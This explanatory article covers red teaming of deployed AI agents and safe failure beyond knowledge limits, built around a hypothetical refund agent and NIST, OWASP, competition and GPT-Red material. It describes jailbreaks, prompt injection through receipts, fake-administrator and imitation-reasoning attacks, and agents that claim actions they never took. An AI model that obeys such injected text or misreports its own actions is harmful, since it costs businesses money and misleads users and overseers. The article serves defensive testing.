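# Adversarial testing of deployed AI systems and safe failure beyond their knowledge limits

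## What adversarial testing and safe failure mean

Adversarial testing, also known as red teaming, is the practice of attacking an AI system with permission, so that its owner can find and fix harmful behaviour before someone else exploits it. Safe failure means that the system is designed to decline, hand over to a person or stop when it meets a question or situation it cannot handle, and to do little damage in the process. Red teaming has its roots in military exercises and computer security, and safe failure in engineering fields such as railways, where a loss of air pressure applies a train's brakes.

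An online furniture shop might have a customer-service agent on its website. The agent runs on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that the shop licenses from an AI company. It reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds without anyone's approval.

A customer writes that he works in the shop's payments team and needs an $80 refund to test the refund tool, and the agent pays it. His message is a jailbreak, a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. He could also have uploaded a receipt with an instruction in tiny print to approve the claim. That would be a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the system reads, which the system wrongly follows.

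The next day another customer asks in good faith whether she can return a mattress after unwrapping it. The shop's files don't mention unwrapped mattresses, but the agent tells her, as fluently as it gives the opening hours, that she has sixty nights to try it. She buys the mattress, and the shop must now keep or break that promise, even though nobody attacked the agent.

### What NIST asks for

Measure 2.6 in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) bears on both failures. The framework is a general guide to managing the risks of AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its central part, the *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

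The clause begins with regular evaluation for safety risks, "as identified in the map function". NIST calls for testing before deployment and again during operation, but sets no interval. Mapping is the stage at which the organisation lists the ways its system could do harm, and the reference to it narrows the clause to the risks on that list. If nobody at the shop thought of receipts with hidden instructions, an evaluation could meet the wording of the clause without testing for them.

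The organisation must then demonstrate that the system is safe and that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains once all safeguards are in place. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harmful behaviour, such as training the model to refuse, a filter, or a ban on an abusive account. Risk tolerance is how much residual risk the organisation is ready to bear, and NIST lets each organisation set its own.

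NIST defines risk by combining how likely an event is with how bad it would be, so the shop can roughly estimate its own. If the agent wrongly pays out in 1 conversation in 2,000, handles 40,000 conversations a month, and uses a refund tool that rejects any payment above $100, the shop will make 20 bad refunds and lose at most $2,000 a month, which the owner may well accept. The 1 in 2,000 rate is the least reliable of these figures. Honest customers send a fairly steady mix of questions, but people repeat and share a trick that has worked once, which makes last month's rate a poor guide to this month's.

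NIST takes its definition of "safe" from an international technical specification, under which a system should not "under defined conditions" endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Money is property in the ordinary sense, so the definition covers the refund agent, though the harm it can do is mild. The next clause of Measure 2.6 extends beyond those defined conditions to a system that "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". For the shop, this could mean that an agent with no policy on mattresses says so and passes the customer to a clerk. Abstention means declining to answer or act because the chance of error is too high. Fallback is the broader term for anything a system does in place of its normal task, such as stopping, undoing its changes or calling a person.

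The item ends by listing what to measure: reliability and robustness, real-time monitoring, and response times when the system fails. A robust system maintains its performance under varied circumstances, and NIST adds that it should also limit harm to people in unexpected settings. For the shop, response time might be the number of minutes between the first bad refund and someone switching off the refund tool.

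The framework is voluntary, and any legal duties a company has come from elsewhere. According to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0 was under revision in mid-2026. NIST will update its *AI RMF Playbook*, the companion volume of suggested actions, once the framework is done. NIST had not published a replacement for Measure 2.6 by late August 2026, so the 2023 wording is the latest known.

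Work on attacks has moved faster. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures and invited comments until 18 December. It focuses on agentic systems, which act through tools as the refund agent does. The draft uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older NIST documents use "AI", but this is only a change in vocabulary. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), from the US medical research agency NIH, explains that an executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term and that NIH applies the existing legal definition of AI to it.

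The Playbook is more practical than the framework. For Measure 2.6, NIST suggests working with experts in the field to stress-test a system under likely strains, such as heavy load or gradual changes in its input data, and beyond its known limitations. Testers should recreate the conditions of past incidents and near-misses, and try chaos engineering, which means deliberately breaking parts of a system to see how the rest responds. The organisation should rehearse and time its response to incidents. It should also record the range of conditions under which the system has been shown to fail safely, then try to widen that range. Such a record ties the claim that a system fails safely to particular conditions, so an outsider can check it.

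Measure 2.6 mentions deliberate attack only in passing. The questions NIST suggests answering in writing include one about what testing the organisation has done to find errors and limitations, with "adversarial or stress testing" in brackets. Red teaming comes under Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, where NIST recommends exercises that put the system under adversarial or stress conditions, show whether it can return to normal, and expose gaps between claimed and actual performance. A shop could therefore work through the suggested actions for 2.6, testing its agent with heavy traffic and strange questions, without ever having anyone try to cheat it.

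### Knowledge limits

Measure 2.6 does not define knowledge limits, but NIST had published a definition sixteen months earlier. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) includes knowledge limits among its principles for systems that give reasons for their output. Under this principle, a system "only operates under conditions for which it was designed", and only when its confidence in its answer is high enough.

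A system can exceed its knowledge limits in two ways, which Phillips and colleagues illustrate with a program that identifies bird species from photographs. A picture of an apple is outside the program's domain, so the program should report that it can find no bird. A badly blurred picture of a bird is within the domain, but the program's confidence in its best guess falls below an internal threshold, so it should report that the picture shows a bird it can't identify.

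Some requests fall outside the refund agent's scope, such as a customer asking for advice on import tax or help with a rival's sofa. Others are within its scope but unclear, such as an order number with a digit missing or a claim that falls between two clauses of the returns policy. The mattress case is harder to classify. The question was about the shop's business and the answer showed no doubt, so a check on the topic would have let it through, and a check on confidence might have done the same. The scheme works only if a system becomes less confident when it becomes less reliable.

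In the 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues say the system should identify and declare its own limits, while under Measure 2.6 it should fail safely beyond those limits, whether or not it detects that it has passed them. The $100 ceiling on refunds partly achieves this without the system having to recognise its limits. In Map 2.2, NIST also wants the people in charge to document the system's knowledge limits and how humans may use and oversee its output.

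Phillips and colleagues were writing about explanations in 2021, and they said that their principles did not cover a system's use in deployment. Applying their definition of knowledge limits to the 2023 framework still seems fair, because the framework refers readers to their report and the term has the same plain meaning in both. Knowledge limits are the range of inputs and conditions within which people can rely on a system's output.

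### What testers attack

The AI company supplies a model, but the customer uses a deployed system, which combines the model with the shop's written instructions, the order database, the refund tool, any filters, and the clerks who take over difficult cases. Test results for the model do not carry over to the system, or the reverse. The AI company may have tested at length whether its model helps with weapons, but never whether it grants refunds it shouldn't, because the company had no refund tool to connect it to. A model that is easily misled may also do no harm in a shop whose refund tool checks every payment against the delivery records. In the framework, NIST warns that developers and deployers may measure risk differently, and that a deployer may fail to see that its own use carries risks the developer did not consider.

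Adversarial testing of the refund agent therefore means attacking the whole system. Testers start from a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what they control and what they want. Here the attacker might be a customer with a real account and order who can type messages and upload pictures, and who wants money. The testers then try an attack, watch the response, adjust and try again.

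A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, the same for every system. From a thousand ordinary questions about returns, the shop could learn how often its agent answers correctly and how it compares with a competitor's product. But none of those questions would have been adjusted to target this agent's weak spots.

Monitoring means watching the system in real use, which NIST lists as a separate item, Measure 2.4. It is needed because laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in operation, as NIST points out, and real customers do things that no tester would think of. But monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened to somebody, and only if it leaves a trace. A jump in refunds shows on a chart the same day, but if the system invents a return policy for mattresses, the conversation looks like any other with a satisfied customer until that customer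 tries to send the mattress back.

### Why the two subjects belong together

Security problems like the payments-team trick can overlap with quality-control problems like the mattress, because an attacker can succeed by moving a system outside the conditions it was built for. Suppose a customer demands money under the shop's "storm guarantee", which does not exist. An agent that invents policies may make up the terms of the guarantee and then pay out under them. The attacker needs no technical skill, only a topic on which the agent has no information and makes up an answer. Others might write in a language that the shop never tested, or paste in forty pages of correspondence. NIST's phrase "made to operate" covers people who push a system past its limits deliberately as well as those who do so by accident.

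Attackers can also target the fallback. Suppose the agent hands confusing cases to a clerk with a short summary. An attacker who knows this can word his message so that the summary reads as if the shop had already agreed to the refund. Or he can send five hundred confusing cases on the Saturday before Christmas and count on tired clerks to approve them. A shop that has tested its handover only with honest customers has no evidence that it would withstand either attack.

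But the overlap is only partial. In the payments-team case, the agent had the refund policy and the customer persuaded it to make an exception, so being better at recognizing what it didn't know might not have helped. Many people also take a system past its limits without meaning any harm, and they probably far outnumber attackers.

### Where opinions divide

Some people argue that skilled testers should regularly attack deployed AI systems. In their view, a system's owners will find its worst flaws only by searching as an opponent would, and they can then fix each flaw they find and test for it again.

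Others assume that some attacks and odd questions will always get through. They would put the effort into designing a system that declines when it is unsure, hands over control or undoes its actions, and has little power to cause harm when it is wrong.

Sceptics argue that adversarial testing can prove that a flaw exists but not that there are none, especially when attackers adapt and the product changes with every update. They conclude that no test can justify calling a system "demonstrated to be safe", and that an honest account has to include the risks nobody measured, which NIST also wants documented.

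Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether a system can detect that a question is beyond its knowledge, since the answer about the mattress sounded like every other answer. They also disagree about whether it is safe to stop or hand over when a customer would be left without help, or when the clerk already has five hundred cases in the queue, and about how many faults stay hidden in a system that nobody attacks. Another dispute is whether the shop, the AI company or an outsider should do the attacking, and whether anyone should be required to.

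## The case for attacking deployed systems regularly, and how it is done

Many advocates of regular attacks on deployed systems also run testing programmes. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI attacks its own models during training and before release. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, issued a manual on the practice in October 2026. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helps analyse large attack competitions. All four organisations have a stake in the practice, but they have also published a good deal of evidence about it.

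CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets.

### Why an opponent finds more

Someone trying to cheat the furniture shop learns from every reply. If the agent turns down an $80 claim because the order is too old, he knows that it checks dates, so he picks a recent order for his next try. Benchmark questions are fixed in advance, so they can't be adjusted in response to the agent's replies.

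In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much it helps an attacker to see the target's responses. They set one language model to trick another into breaking its instructions. The attacking model either made a number of separate attempts or made the same number in sequence, seeing how the target responded each time. The sequential attacker succeeded on more of the tasks, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

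Attackers also look for the weakest part of a product, which may not be the part its makers worried about. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Microsoft's team, which had attacked more than 100 products by October 2024. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused to help with illegal activity when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions inside an image. In a video-processing application, the team found a flaw that questioning the AI model would not have revealed. The application used outdated conversion software, through which an attacker might have reached the service's internal systems.

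Some attacks use a model's internal mathematics to compute a harmful input, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that hand-written tricks often worked just as well. They recommend trying those tricks first, because real attackers do. A furniture shop with no mathematicians on its staff could also use them to test its system.

Regular attacks are also worthwhile because owners can repair what testers find. The video service updated the faulty software and isolated it from the network. Flaws in a model's behaviour are harder to remove, and Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect this work to end. Their goal, borrowed from computer security, is to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain. They predict that prompt injection will eventually resemble the buffer overflow, a memory error that was common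 in the early 2000s and that better engineering has since largely contained. That may be optimistic, because programmers can prevent most buffer overflows by choosing a language that checks memory use, while nobody has found an equally general remedy for models that take instructions in plain English.

A customer who spends three hours finding a trick worth $80 gains little for his effort, but if he posts it online, everyone who reads it can collect $80 for a minute's work. The shop therefore has to find such tricks before they spread, or block them soon after, and a single thorough test before launch won't achieve that.

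Microsoft expressed a similar view when it released new testing tools in May 2026. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026) quotes the company as calling for "a continuous engineering discipline rather than a periodic checkpoint". One of the tools, RAMPART, is for engineers still developing an agent. It builds on PyRIT, an older Microsoft framework that security researchers mostly use to probe finished systems.

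### One cycle with the refund agent

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained them when a draft came out in July. During reconnaissance, for example, testers may work out which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses requests. Under persistence, they check whether a successful attack can outlast the conversation, perhaps by corrupting the agent's stored memory. A furniture shop can follow the same course on a smaller scale. (The shop's figures here are invented.)

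The owner first decides what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it, because the findings are then more likely to matter in practice. The owner worries about paying refunds that nobody is owed, revealing one customer's address to another, and making promises the shop can't keep. Each could arise in several places, so the testers need a working copy of the whole deployed system, including the clerks' queue. They connect the refund tool to a dummy account and fill the database with fictional customers.

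The shop next defines its threat model. The attacker is again a dishonest customer with a real account and order. He can open as many conversations as he likes, but he can't read the agent's instructions or edit the database. Microsoft's team also plays users who mean no harm, so the shop adds a customer who misunderstands the returns policy and keeps rephrasing the same question.

Before anyone attacks, the shop writes down what will count as a failure. Calling the refund tool for an order with no return and no damage report on file is a failure, whatever the agent tells the customer and even if the $100 ceiling blocks the payment. A promise counts if it goes beyond the shop's policy and a customer could reasonably rely on it. Refusing a refund the shop owes is also a failure. If the shop left these decisions until after the test, the people who built the agent would be tempted to explain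 away the awkward cases.

Different testers find different problems. A clerk who has dealt with refund fraud knows which stories people tell, and a security specialist knows how to hide an instruction in a file. If the shop also sells in Spanish, it needs a tester who speaks Spanish. Automated tools such as PyRIT can try thousands of variations overnight, but Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to set priorities, design attacks on the whole system and judge how a reply would come across to someone in distress.

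Microsoft has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It argues in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) that testing for many of the highest-risk failures requires specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully supply. It announced an External Red Team Alliance, which combines gifts to 18 university labs on six continents with a network of specialists who can take part in Microsoft's own tests. One research group received $25,000 with no conditions attached, according to NYU (2026). Such gifts protect the labs' independence but don't require them to test Microsoft products, so only the specialist network adds testers directly.

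The testers then try each attack many times, because language models choose their words partly at random and an attack that fails once may work the next time. Suppose they upload the same doctored receipt in 50 fresh conversations and the agent pays out in four of them, a success rate of 8%. An attacker who opens 20 conversations would then have about an 81% chance of at least one payment (1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.81), if the attempts are independent. For the same reason, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt 50 times when they examined an image generator for gender bias.

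By the end of the week the shop has 2,000 test conversations, too many for its staff to read. A short program can check the refund log to determine with certainty whether the agent called the tool. Unauthorised promises are harder to detect because they depend on wording, so the shop has a second language model read the transcripts. It flags 120, and a clerk reads those and confirms 90. To estimate how many the model missed, the clerk also reads a random 200 of the 1,880 it didn't flag and finds four unauthorised promises. If that sample is typical, the model missed about 38 and caught only around 70% of the total.

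Models score some kinds of failure better than others. Bullwinkel and colleagues trust a model to recognise hate speech, but they call in experts for medicine or cybersecurity. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, Bousetouane (2026) recommends separating failures that anyone can verify in the logs from scores that a model assigns. Bousetouane, who works for a company that makes evaluation software, tested finance, healthcare and coding agents over 23,500 turns of conversation. Some agents claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool to do so. Similarly, the shop's agent might tell a customer that her refund is on its way without issuing it. The conversation would look normal, and the mistake would be visible only in the log.

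The team then ranks its findings by how much harm each could do and how easily someone could repeat it. Any customer can use the receipt trick, but it costs the shop at most $100 each time. The agent revealed another customer's address only twice in the whole test, but the owner ranks this leak first because nobody can take the information back once it is out.

As for the receipts, the easiest repair is a new line in the agent's instructions telling it to ignore orders in pictures. But the next attacker may get the agent to disregard that line. Changing the refund tool so that it pays only when the shop's records contain a return or a damage report is more reliable, because the tool applies that rule regardless of the agent's output. The rule also blocks honest customers whose parcels are still in the post. When the shop runs 500 genuine claims through the agent, it wrongly refuses 45, compared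 with 10 before the repair. The owner therefore sends claims with no matching record to a clerk, and wrongful refusals fall to 12.

Running the genuine claims also answers a common objection to testing by attack, which is that a system can pass by refusing everything. An agent that never paid a refund would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to the shop. OpenAI accepts in *GPT‑Red* (2026), an announcement about its automated attacker, that a model which does less is naturally harder to attack, and says that this is not useful robustness. The remedy is to measure wrongful refusals on the same version of the system and report them next to the attack results. Bousetouane goes a little further and counts a safe refusal as a failure if it leaves the user's problem unsolved.

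Finally, the team saves the doctored receipt and a few dozen variations as a regression test, which runs automatically after every change. NeuralTrust describes the same step in OWASP's draft manual, where testers also write a detection rule for each successful attack and give it to the people who monitor the live system. But a regression test shows only that old attacks still fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new weaknesses. An attacker may also find a way around the repairs. The testers therefore attack the repaired agent again, this time knowing how the repair works. In a separate OWASP guide, *AI security testing*, the owner also calculates the residual risk after the repairs and then tests the system again.

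### When to test again, and what to record

The shop should retest after any change that could affect how the agent behaves, such as new instructions, a new tool, a higher refund ceiling or a new source of data like suppliers' emails. A new model is an especially good reason to retest, and the AI company may introduce one on its own schedule.

Replacing the model can greatly change how many attacks succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, reran a collection of successful attacks on two generations of Google's model. Of these attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The gap is partly due to some of the attacks having been written for the older model, and a company can't count on a newer model always doing better. Changing a setting can also matter. The same collection succeeded 30% of the time against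 Kimi K2, a Chinese model, with step-by-step reasoning on and 35% with it off.

An incident, a near miss, or news of an attack on a similar product should prompt a new test. Tests should also be repeated regularly, because attackers keep learning even if the agent doesn't change. The right interval depends on the agent. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their results every quarter, which might be about right for an agent that pays out money. Once a year may be enough for one that only gives out opening hours.

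For each round, the shop records the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. NeuralTrust mentions several other measures in the OWASP draft. Recall is the share of real failures that the scoring catches, which was about 70% for the shop's second model. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable conversations that the scoring wrongly flags. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which was 81% for 20 doctored receipts. Pass@k is often the most useful measure for an owner, since an attacker needs only one success and can usually try again.

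The same record should include wrongful refusals and time to repair, counted from when the team confirms a flaw until the fix is live. If 30 people a day each use a trick to collect $80, the shop loses $2,400 a day, so it loses $21,600 during a nine-day repair and $4,800 during a two-day one. The shop should also record how many old attacks start working again after an update, to see whether its repairs last.

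### What the public competitions found

A small team can think of only so many attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs an online arena where anyone can attack AI agents for prize money. Two of its competitions have produced much of the public evidence on how well agents resist attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers built simulated workplaces, gave each agent tools and a policy, and asked participants to make the agent break it, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. Participants didn't know which company's model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each entry, and anyone who disagreed could appeal to human experts from government institutes.

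Dziemian and colleagues describe a late-2025 competition focused on prompt injection. Participants controlled one item the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no hint of it in the reply to the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10.

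| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The last row needs careful reading because a success rate depends on what the successes are divided by. Zou and colleagues give an overall rate of 12.7%, but they divided by user sessions, not attempts. In the later competition, participants could try an attack, read the reply and ask for a verdict only if it seemed promising. Dividing that competition's 8,648 successes by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging gives 12.8%, four times its rate per attempt of 3.2%. Comparing the 12.7% from spring with the 3.2% from late 2025 would therefore suggest a large improvement that came entirely from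 the difference in counting. The two competitions had similar rates per attempt, but this doesn't mean that nothing had changed, since the models, tasks and rules were all different.

Microsoft, CAISI and NIST will develop shared datasets and procedures so that different teams can reproduce one another's adversarial tests, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

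In the spring competition, participants successfully attacked every model in every scenario. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for messages typed to the agent. Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models violated their policies in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models violated them in nearly all scenarios.

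The late-2025 results varied much more from model to model. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. CAISI concludes that such comparisons can help buyers choose a model, and for the furniture shop this may be the most practical use of a competition. These figures are of little help now because newer models have replaced those tested.

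Attacks that beat strong models often worked on other models too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. One participant wrote every version of a template that, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the overall results, which suggests that who does the testing matters at least as much as how many testers there are.

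Competitors had advantages that a real attacker would probably lack. They could read the conversation before planting their instruction, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker gets one opportunity and can't respond to what the agent does. There is a separate dispute over what a low rate proves about a system's safety.

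Competitions also produce large collections of attacks that can be reused as a standard test, but critics object that these collections soon become outdated. OpenAI's own results support this objection. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the late-2025 competition on GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026, none of them worked, so a company relying on the old set would have given its model a perfect score. New attacks written by an automated attacker for the same scenarios did sometimes succeed, though in fewer than 4% of attempts.

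Supporters of regular attack can accept this objection, since it is an argument for testing again with new attacks. Old attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check whether a particular repair has held. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company reopened its contest arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on AI agents.

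### Automated attackers

People are slow and expensive, and OpenAI argues that they can't write enough attacks, or varied enough ones, to train a model on. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the company was already using an automated attacker to find and patch flaws in its web-browsing agent. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger effort. It used about as much computing power as the later training stages of the company's recent commercial models.

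OpenAI trained GPT-Red by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The training is a form of self-play, in which attacker and defender learn by competing with each other. Each round starts from an ordinary task, such as searching a user's files. The training program picks a spot where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as a search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as extracting private data. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the defender's response. Automatic checks then reject any final version that goes beyond the threat model, for instance by altering something an outsider couldn't reach, and GPT-Red receives no reward for it.

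If the attack passes, the program plants it and lets the defender continue its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing its user's original request, so it would lose reward by refusing every task. Both models then update, which makes the next round harder for each. In early trials with one defender, GPT-Red settled on a narrow set of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against many defenders at once, so it had to look for each one's particular weakness.

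To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the late-2025 competition on its own computers, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, and the human competitors found one in 13%. GPT-Red's special training explains only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, an ordinary OpenAI model, as an attacker. With a single attack and no practice on the target, it did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could practise. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so the comparison did not test people's ability to think of new ones. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not universally better than human testers.

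OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The clearest gain was against text that imitates a model's private reasoning so that the model treats it as its own. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. OpenAI calls this a novel class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, but people had used the same idea before. Zou and colleagues list imitation reasoning among the common tricks of spring 2025, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy in the later competition. GPT-Red may have found the idea independently or found a stronger version of it.

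How secure GPT-5.6 looks depends on the attacks used to test it. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts to override a developer's instructions through messages typed in the conversation succeeded. Wallace and colleagues also ran a harder test of instructions hidden in outside material, for which they kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of the training. The model resisted between just over half and 89% of those attacks, depending on the set. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but the results on unfamiliar material were clearly weaker.

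OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 lost none of its ordinary abilities and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It tested for both, but the announcement gives no figures for wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell how much these changed. Those figures would matter to the furniture shop as much as the attack results.

The shop can't use GPT-Red itself, because OpenAI withholds it from the public to keep it from criminals. At best, the shop can benefit indirectly by licensing a model that was trained against it. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, attacks that build up over several messages, and requests for forbidden content. A fraudster who sends a doctored receipt and develops a false story over several messages would be using the first two methods, so the shop still has good reason to test for them itself.

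OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live product similar to the refund agent, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three tasks: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red managed all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator, much as the shop's fraudster claimed to work in the payments team. OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were still in testing when it published the results in July 2026.

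## The case for building systems that decline when they are unsure

Suppose the furniture shop sells 40 kinds of product, accepts 12 reasons for a return, and tracks six stages of delivery and five ways to pay. That makes 14,400 combinations. The shop's 2,000 test conversations could cover at most 14% of them, and the number of combinations grows whenever the shop adds a product. Many designers conclude that no list of tests can cover every situation, so the system has to recognise doubtful cases and decline them.

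Testers of a shop's AI agent have to anticipate a question about an unwrapped mattress, but the agent receives the actual question and can check it against the shop's files before replying. A rule such as "pass the customer to a clerk if you are less than 90% sure" also applies to questions nobody anticipated, whereas a repair usually fixes a flaw someone has already found.

Designers can also argue that it is easier for a system to recognise that it doesn't know an answer than to learn the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, while a model that knows a little has to work out how far to trust its answer. Even so, OpenAI says that judging confidence well takes much less computation than being right. It therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements,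 are inevitable. The shop's agent is more like the model that knows a little Māori, though, because its training text included many returns policies but not this shop's policy on mattresses.

### When declining pays

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a system 1 point for success, *c* points for declining and 0 for an error, where *c* lies between 0 and 1. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average and declining always earns *c*. It should therefore answer only if *p* is greater than *c*.

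The shop can work out *c* from its own costs. Suppose that, compared with passing the question on, a correct answer saves $4 of a clerk's time and a wrong one costs $36 in refunds and apologies. Answering is then worth 4*p* − 36(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.9, so the shop should set *c* at 0.9.

This rule is much older than language models. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived it for pattern recognition, and *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the reject option back to Chow's work in 1957. Chow used losses instead of rewards. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, the system declines when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from declining. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of *d*, the system declines when 1 − *p* is greater than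 *d*, which is the same rule as before with *c* equal to 1 − *d*.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn the rule into an exam instruction. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

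which is above zero only when *p* is above *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 and 0.9 gives 9. The shop loses nine times as much from a wrong answer as it gains from a right one, so its threshold is again 0.9. In fact *t* and *c* are the same number. Subtracting *c* from the rewards 1, *c* and 0, then dividing by 1 − *c*, gives 1, 0 and −*c*/(1 − *c*).

A single confidence threshold won't suit every question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight a lift can carry. The shop might let its agent answer questions about sofa colours at 60% confidence but require 95% before it promises a refund.

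### Why models guess

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The threshold *t* is then zero, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point by guessing, but is certain to score zero if it says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing made-up details.

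OpenAI's own models show how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports these results for two of its 2025 models:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini would score −51. A program that always declined would score zero, higher than both.

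Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this trains models to guess. The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much of the guessing in real products comes from benchmarks, which depends on how AI companies make decisions.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models make things up even before anyone grades them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Such a model can also sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether it gives each statement more than a certain probability. Its error rate when writing will be at least about twice its error rate when sorting, so a model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training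 text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. These results apply to a model whose probabilities roughly match its training text, and later training can change those probabilities.

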